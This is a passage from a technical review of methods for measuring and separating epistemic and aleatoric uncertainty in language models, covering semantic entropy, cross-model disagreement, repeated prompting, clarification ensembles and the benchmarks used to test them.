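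Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is at most 0.32 nats, one answer has a probability of at least 0.9. The error is then at most 0.11 nats if that answer is right and at least 2.30 nats if it is wrong. A model with a small average error can't often be wrong in this way. For example, if the average is 0.5 nats and 80 per cent of the model's predictions have an entropy this low, at least 73 per cent of those must give the right answer the highest probability, but the rest can be confident mistakes.

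Neither guarantee holds when the number of right answers is unknown. For any probabilities a model gives, the true distribution could match them exactly, making the error zero, or put all its probability on the model's least likely answer, making the error at least ln *K* for *K* possible answers. No formula that uses only the model's probabilities can distinguish these cases, regardless of how many samples the model generates.

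Ensembles have the same difficulty. When two models each put all their probability on a different answer, their mutual information is the highest possible. But if both answers are right and equally likely, the average of the two models' predictions matches the true distribution exactly.

The proofs don't rule out estimating epistemic error when there is separate information about how much the right answers vary. For instance, if the true distribution is known to be nearly even, low entropy in the model's predictions reliably indicates error. Clarifying a question can reveal ambiguity in its wording, but it doesn't help with the fire triangle question, which is already clearly worded.

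### Estimating the true probabilities

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer probabilities. They took questions from *MAQA* and from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions that people had typed into Google, and had a language model reword them to ask for a single answer. They then searched 65 million passages of the English Wikipedia for each answer together with a keyword from the question, and used Gemma 3 12B to check whether each passage stated the fact. They treated each answer's share of the confirmed passages as its true probability. In a question about princesses in the film *Frozen*, Elsa had 188 passages and Anna 91, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

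The MAQA\* set has 468 questions and AmbigQA\* has 2,553, excluding questions in which any answer had no passages. The right answers varied more in MAQA\*, where the true distribution had an average entropy of 1.11 nats, compared with 0.64 in AmbigQA\*.

Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions, and the measures performed about as badly with them. This shows that the counts are fairly stable, but not that they are the right target. Tomov and colleagues assume that an ideal model would name each answer as often as the training text states the corresponding fact. They note that models do better on questions whose facts appear more often, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies with unlimited data. There is also no obvious reason for a model to say "fuel" slightly more often than "heat" when a user wants one component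 of the fire triangle. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reuses both question sets and describes the counts as valuable because they don't depend on any model's predictions.

### How far the scores fall

The researchers drew 30 answers to each question to estimate a model's distribution and compute its epistemic error. They scored each measure by the probability that, of two questions, it gives the higher uncertainty to the one with the larger error. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA served as the set with one right answer per question. These are the results for the base version of Gemma 3 12B, except for the ensemble, which combines it with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B:

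| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Small network trained on hidden states | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

In the other five models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.87 on TriviaQA, between 0.52 and 0.59 on MAQA\*, and between 0.57 and 0.67 on AmbigQA\*. Tomov and colleagues' description of performance under ambiguity as close to random is accurate for MAQA\* but overstated for AmbigQA\*. When semantic entropy only had to separate errors above 0.69 nats from smaller ones, Gemma's AUROC on AmbigQA\* was 0.75, partly because one answer to many of those questions is far more common than the others. *MAQA* had already found a similar contrast with a different task, in which models had to list all the right answers.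 Having several right answers lowered the AUROC of uncertainty measures much more on MAQA's questions than on AmbigQA's.

Scores fell steadily as the entropy of the true distribution rose. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores were below 0.5, meaning that higher uncertainty tended to accompany a smaller error, as in the fire triangle example. Results from the trained network suggest that the error is also hard to estimate from hidden states, although the proofs do not cover hidden states.

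Larger models again had more trouble with questions that have several right answers. Across Gemma models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one suggested above for Llama 70B.

After chat training, the models gave the same answer almost every time, even when the true distribution was spread out. This increased their epistemic error under the definition used here and left less variation for semantic entropy to measure. On TriviaQA, Gemma's score dropped from 0.91 to 0.76.

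A model can have a large epistemic error in this sense and still answer correctly. A model that always replies "heat" is right every time, but its error is large because it gives too little probability to fuel and oxygen. A measure that assigns low uncertainty here fails the test of Tomov and colleagues but passes the one in *Why Don't You Know?*. The near-random scores therefore don't imply that the same measures are useless for finding wrong answers.

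### Predicting wrong answers to ambiguous questions

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this directly. They used the original AmbigQA, where one question asks what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. "Dyslexia" and "anagram" are both acceptable. An answer counted as right if it agreed with any acceptable answer. A small network then learned to predict errors from one uncertainty measure or from six together. For Llama 3.1 8B, the PRRs were:

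| Input to the network | Unambiguous questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| All six measures | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Ambiguity made errors harder to predict, but the scores stayed far above zero, the score expected from random rejection. Training the network probably doesn't explain why the scores stayed above zero, because a network with a single measure as input can do little more than rescale that measure. The result agrees better with the moderate declines in *Why Don't You Know?* than with a general drop to chance.

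Staliūnaitė and colleagues also report that the network predicts better when its input includes whether a question is ambiguous, though their results for Qwen3 14B suggest that the benefit is modest. On AmbigQA, the PRR of semantic entropy rose from 0.42 to 0.47 when a separate network handled the questions that people had labelled ambiguous, and to 0.51 when a classifier's estimate of ambiguity replaced the labels. An estimate should not normally beat the labels it was trained to reproduce, but the classifier used uncertainty measures as input, so its estimate may have carried extra information about errors. When all six measures were used as input, the human labels raised PRR only from 0.56 to 0.58.

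Tomov and colleagues treat TriviaQA as free of ambiguity, but Staliūnaitė and colleagues put the share of ambiguous questions at about 16 per cent. However, the accuracies that Staliūnaitė and colleagues report for ambiguous and unambiguous questions imply that their automatic labels marked nearly half of the questions as ambiguous. The labels may therefore be too broad, which could explain why Llama's PRRs for the two groups were similar, at 0.86 and 0.83. Even so, a trivia set may include questions with more than one right answer.

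### Exact probabilities from simulated cases

Wikipedia counts only estimate the true distribution. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid the estimate by simulating the process that produces each outcome. They built three artificial settings, in which a model has to predict whether a journal will accept a paper, whether an AI agent has hidden a secret in a file name, or whether a company will default on its debt. In the company example:

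1. The program draws the company's characteristics from a distribution that the researchers specified.
2. A fixed rule determines from these characteristics whether the company defaults.
3. The program writes a memo that reveals only some of the characteristics.
4. It averages over the hidden characteristics to compute the exact probability of default, given the memo.

For one memo, this probability is 0.123. A model that reports 0.30 has an epistemic error of 0.09 nats by the same KL formula as before. A single outcome isn't enough to detect this error, because if the company defaults, a forecast of 0.30 scores better than the correct 0.123.

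Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes and compared the models' probabilities with the exact ones. Eight were generative models and eight were "decision models", which are built to return a probability. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest average error on journal decisions, and Sonnet 5.5 had the smallest on company defaults and hidden secrets. More examples made one decision model, Jev, more accurate on journal decisions and company defaults but hardly changed its results on hidden secrets. The improvement fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty, because more data reduced the error while the exact probabilities stayed the same.

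This comparison supports using KL divergence as a measure of epistemic error, but it doesn't test the claim that entropy fails. It scores the probabilities models report for yes-or-no outcomes, whereas Tomov and colleagues compared the entropy of sampled answers with the error across questions of varying ambiguity. The simulated cases could support that test too, since the researchers can vary how predictable an outcome is by changing how many characteristics they hide.

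## Attempts to measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty with an ensemble would require training several large models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that the mutual-information term of the entropy formula has no tractable estimator for models of this size. Researchers have therefore looked for extra information in ways that take less computation, such as comparing a model with other existing models, showing it its earlier answers, or having it answer several clarified versions of a question.

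### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, assume that a larger model is closer to the truth than a smaller one. If the small model is uncertain about the next token and the large one is confident, they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, because a better model has removed it. If both are uncertain, they call the uncertainty "aleatoric-like". For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many.

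They wanted to recognize the difference without running the large model each time:

1. They ran both models on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended.
2. They kept the tokens where the small model's entropy lay in a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats), so that this entropy alone revealed little about the large model's.
3. They labelled a token epistemic if the large model's entropy was close to zero and aleatoric if it lay in the same band as the small model's. They dropped the tokens in between.
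4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the small model's hidden states.

The table gives the AUROC for telling the two labels apart. The classifiers trained only on Wikipedia.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
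| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

A threshold on the small model's entropy reached only 0.54 to 0.59 on Wikipedia. The models date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they are good evidence that hidden states can contain information the entropy lacks about the type of uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues made the task easier by dropping the tokens in between. When they kept these tokens, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 85 to about 75 per cent.

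The labels are the method's weak point, because the large model can lack the same fact as the small one. Both models would be uncertain about an invented organism, for example, and the method would label that uncertainty aleatoric although it comes entirely from missing knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the large model's knowledge cause labeling errors.

### Disagreement between models of similar size

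*Semantic entropy* and similar measures miss an error that a model repeats in every sample. A different model may not make the same error. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a 2025 workshop paper, therefore measures how much more a model's answers differ from those of other models than from one another. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the same approach in more detail. It needs only the text of the answers:

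Aleatoric score = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

Total score = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the other models

Epistemic score = total score − aleatoric score

The aleatoric score is the same as the degree score. The next table shows the results of applying the formulas to the Olympics question, where two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same city and 0 if they name different cities.

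| The model's answers | The other models' answers | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Stockholm | Always Helsinki | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Stockholm | Always Stockholm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helsinki 70%, Stockholm 20%, Oslo 10% | Always Helsinki | 0.46 | −0.16 | 0.30 |

The method catches the consistent error in the first row. In the second row, all the models have learned the same mistake, so every score is zero. Comparison with a larger model also fails here, because if both models confidently answer Stockholm, the small model shows no uncertainty to classify. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data can hide epistemic uncertainty in this way.

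The third row shows that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe these scores only loosely. Like the entropy of a single model, the formula counts the spread over three cities as aleatoric, and it gives a negative epistemic score. The total score is easier to interpret because it measures how much other models disagree with this one.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared two answers from each model with ten from one model. The total score had a higher average AUROC than the aleatoric score on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 in translation. On SimpleQA (short factual questions), AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5 per cent of answers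 with the lowest aleatoric scores, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right ones, as the method predicts.

The practical benefit was smaller than these AUROCs suggest. Using the total score instead of the aleatoric score to reject the most uncertain 20 per cent of answers raised accuracy on the rest from 66.2 to 69.2 per cent on HotpotQA and from 69.0 to 70.2 per cent on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA it lowered accuracy from 75.0 to 73.0 per cent, although the total score did better there over the full range of rejection rates. The limited gains on TruthfulQA may arise because different models are likely to share the misconceptions it targets. Hamidieh and colleagues instead attribute them to the dataset's variety of valid answers, and both explanations may be right.

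Models can also disagree when their answers are all correct. For example, if one model names heat as a component of the fire triangle and another names fuel, the epistemic score rises. Across datasets, the epistemic score worked best where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72). It worked poorly on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable.

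Larger, more capable comparison models helped more on TriviaQA, so part of the improvement may come from checking the answers against a better source. A user with access to a better model could use its answers instead.

### Showing a model its earlier answers

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes repeated prompting, which needs only one model. As Hamidieh and colleagues describe it, a program repeats the question with earlier responses added to the prompt and checks whether the answer probabilities change. The assumption is that they shouldn't change if the model has learned the answer, or has learned that several answers are right. If it hasn't, it may copy an earlier response.

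Mutual information turns this dependence into a number. Let *A* be the first reply and *B* the reply given after the model has seen *A*. Suppose that correct replies would be independent draws from a true distribution *p\**. The gap between the model's distribution over pairs of replies and the true one then splits exactly:

KL(*p*(*A*, *B*) ‖ *p\**(*A*) *p\**(*B*)) = I(*A*; *B*) + KL(*p*(*A*) ‖ *p\**) + KL(*p*(*B*) ‖ *p\**)

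The last two terms can't be negative, so the gap is at least as large as the mutual information I(*A*; *B*). A program can estimate this lower bound without knowing the true distribution.

Suppose a model's first reply is Helsinki or Stockholm with probability 0.5 each, and that when the prompt already contains one of these cities, the model repeats it 90 per cent of the time. The second reply has an entropy of 0.69 nats overall and 0.33 nats given the first. The mutual information between the two replies is the difference, 0.37 nats. The table compares this case with three others.

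| Model's behaviour | Entropy of first reply | Mutual information | Does the model lack knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses Helsinki or Stockholm, usually repeats the earlier reply | 0.69 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Names any component of the fire triangle, ignores the earlier reply | 1.10 | 0 | No |
| Names any component of the fire triangle, never repeats the earlier reply | 1.10 | 0.41 | No |
| Always answers Stockholm | 0 | 0 | Yes |

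In the first two rows, mutual information identifies the model that lacks knowledge, but entropy ranks the two models in the wrong order. The third row is a false positive because the model treats the repeated question as a request for another example, which breaks the assumption of independence. In the fourth row, the bound is zero although the model is wrong, so a low value doesn't show that a model knows the answer.

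Tomov and colleagues proved that a model's epistemic error can't be determined from its answer probabilities alone when the number of right answers is unknown. The bound is consistent with this result because it concerns pairs of replies. In the third row, each reply has exactly the right distribution on its own, and the whole gap comes from the dependence between the replies.

The evidence for repeated prompting is limited. Hamidieh and colleagues write that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report gains mainly on questions with several right answers, and little benefit on ordinary questions with only one.

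Ahdritz and colleagues tested a related idea on single tokens. They first trained a small model on artificial questions, each beginning with a marker for its type, "epistemic" or "aleatoric". Epistemic questions had a fixed answer the model could memorize, while aleatoric ones got a new random answer each time. The trained model copied a hint in the prompt for epistemic questions, even when the hint was wrong, and ignored it for aleatoric ones.

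One experiment on real text gave the model its own most likely next tokens as hints and measured how far its entropy fell. With a larger model again supplying the labels, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.71 for LLaMA but only 0.53 to 0.54 for Pythia, which is close to chance. In one LLaMA test, removing the marker that separates documents in the prompt lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. Real models don't copy hints selectively enough for this test to be dependable.

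*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) also derives a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty, but for a model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. The method uses carefully chosen auxiliary queries to obtain an upper bound on aleatoric uncertainty, then subtracts that bound from the total uncertainty to get the lower bound on the epistemic part.

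### Splitting the variation by clarification

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, vary the question instead of the model:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, each of which settles its meaning differently.
2. The model under test answers each clarified question several times.
3. The program groups the answers by meaning and averages their distributions over the clarifications.
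4. It splits the entropy of this average into variation between clarifications and variation within them.

The formula has the same form as the one for an ensemble, with clarifications *C* in place of models:

total entropy = I(*Y*; *C*) + average entropy of the answers *Y* to each clarified question

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that disagreement between models counts as epistemic uncertainty, while disagreement between readings of a question counts as aleatoric. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) applies the same kind of split to paraphrases and calls the variation between them epistemic. This is consistent, because a paraphrase doesn't change the right answer, so any variation it causes comes from the model. The labels therefore depend on what the researcher varies, not on the formula used to split the uncertainty.

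Suppose a user asks which city hosted the 1952 Olympics, and the two clarifications specify the Summer Games (Helsinki) and the Winter Games (Oslo).

| Answer for Summer | Answer for Winter | Total | Between readings (aleatoric) | Within readings (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Oslo | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Helsinki or Stockholm | Oslo or Stockholm | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Stockholm | Stockholm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

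When the model knows both answers, the method correctly attributes all the uncertainty to the question. In the second row, for each reading, the model chooses between two cities with equal probability. The question is still as ambiguous, but the aleatoric estimate has halved. In the third row, the scores don't reflect the ambiguity at all.

Hou and colleagues tested whether the aleatoric term could identify ambiguous questions, using GPT-3.5 and 200 questions from AmbigQA. With clarifications by GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy and 0.54 for the aleatoric term from an imitated ensemble, made by putting different sets of worked examples in the prompt. With the dataset's own clarifications, the AUROC rose to 0.90, so finding the right readings was the main difficulty. On artificial tasks with deliberately obvious ambiguities in the instructions, GPT-3.5's own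 clarifications were enough for an AUROC of 0.81.

These tests support only the aleatoric estimate. Hou and colleagues can interpret the remaining uncertainty as epistemic only if they assume that ambiguous input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. They say that their main interest is the aleatoric term. The assumption fails for the fire triangle question, which is unambiguous but has three correct answers. A model that names all three components equally often would get an epistemic score of 1.10 nats even though all its answers are correct.

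### Measuring ambiguity without answers

In *From Answers to Interpretations* (September 2026), Nahum, Nayman and colleagues object to using answers to measure ambiguity at all. They argue that answers add nothing if each reading leads to a different one, and that a model's ignorance can make its answers misleading. The answers can hide ambiguity, as in the Olympics example, or falsely suggest it if the model responds differently to two clarifications with the same meaning. Nahum and colleagues' program instead groups the clarifications by meaning, estimates how likely each reading is, and computes the entropy over the readings.

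They tested whether a model's ignorance affects the older method by keeping the clarifications fixed and changing only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, smaller models gave AUROCs up to 4.2 percentage points lower than larger ones from the same family. This supports their objection, because an estimate of a question's ambiguity should not depend on which model answers it.

A second result is less persuasive. The new aleatoric estimate usually correlated less strongly with the epistemic estimate than the old one did. This is partly to be expected, because the old estimates both came from the same answers and the new one doesn't use them. Random numbers would also correlate weakly with the epistemic estimate.

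The new method's AUROC for detecting ambiguity averaged 0.633 across questions about text, questions about images and database requests, compared with 0.609 for the best method that uses answers. On AmbigQA the two were practically equal. The new method's clearer advantage is that it generated 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. It gives no epistemic estimate, and it relies on a model to generate the possible interpretations.

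Tang, Tomov and colleagues argued in *What Is a Clarification?* (October 2026) that the answering model's knowledge should matter after all when deciding how it should respond. They distinguish "world ambiguity", the number of right answers a question allows, from "model ambiguity", the number of those answers the model can give. The question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A model that knows only one of the films can give only one of these answers, even though the question is ambiguous.

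CircleClar has the model list possible answers to a question and write a clarification of the question that fits each one. The model then answers each clarified question several times, and CircleClar keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The model should abstain if no answers remain, answer if one remains, and ask the user if several remain.

CircleClar recovered the set of answers best in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage shrank with stronger models, and on database requests, asking GPT-5.5 once to list all plausible answers worked slightly better than CircleClar. Most other methods were close to chance at detecting model ambiguity, but this comparison is demanding for them because the 1,000 questions from AmbigQA were all ambiguous in the ordinary sense. Even a perfect detector of world ambiguity would give no basis for ranking one question above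 another.

The reference answers also favour CircleClar somewhat, because Tang and colleagues counted an answer as available to a model if the model reliably gave it in response to a clarified question, which resembles CircleClar's own final step. As they acknowledge, a false answer passes this check if the model repeats it consistently, so a model that always answers Stockholm would keep Stockholm on its list.

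### Tests on unfamiliar material

Only the comparison with a larger model included a clear out-of-distribution test, which used new kinds of text. Ahdritz and colleagues trained their classifiers on Wikipedia, and the classifiers still worked on code, parliamentary proceedings and forum posts. These formats were new to the classifiers but probably familiar to the language models. The main experiments on cross-model disagreement and clarification used established question sets and tasks, with no separate test on invented entities or later events. The token-level version of repeated prompting was tested on recent Wikipedia articles, but without a separate score for new facts.

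It is hard to predict how the methods would do on a dataset like ALCUNA. Several models might invent different habitats for an unknown organism, which would correctly raise the cross-model score. Or they might all infer the same wrong habitat from its name, which would keep the score low. A clarifying model that doesn't recognize the name "Alcuna" could suggest that the user means either an alpaca or a vicuna, which would make missing knowledge look like ambiguity.

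A direct test would vary the two sources of uncertainty independently, using clear and ambiguous questions about both real and invented organisms. A good epistemic score should rise when the organism is invented, regardless of how clear the wording is, and a good aleatoric score should rise when the wording is ambiguous, whether or not the organism exists.

### Does the division suit a conversation?

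Kirchhof and colleagues argue that separate scores for the two kinds of uncertainty would not suit interactive systems, even if the scores were accurate. A chatbot can ask the user to clarify, so the ambiguity about the 1952 Olympics is aleatoric if we consider only the user's first message, but epistemic if we include the user's reply. They cite a view from engineering that such uncertainty is epistemic until the system decides to stop asking, so the label depends on the designer's plans rather than on the user's question.

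They propose a separate category, "underspecification uncertainty", for cases where the user hasn't given all the necessary information or made the task clear. They also want systems to explain which answers are possible and what would decide between them, instead of only giving a number. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this category to agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and warns that agents tend to be overconfident, which makes the signals for asking a question less reliable. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for research to move to interactive settings, since most of it still concerns single questions and answers.

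Kirchhof and colleagues themselves give reasons to keep the older terms. The terms are widely understood as a rough description of what a method is for, and the distinction still helps researchers choose which training examples to label next. Anyone who uses the terms should define them and say what the estimate is meant to achieve.

The objection is a convincing criticism of the labels, but it weakens the measurements less. In the method of Hou and colleagues, variation between readings shows that a clarifying question could help, whether we call that variation aleatoric uncertainty or underspecification. The division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also becomes definite once a designer states what the system can do. The uncertainty caused by the missing word "Summer" is reducible for a chatbot, because the user can supply the word, but irreducible for a program that processes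 stored questions overnight with nobody to ask.
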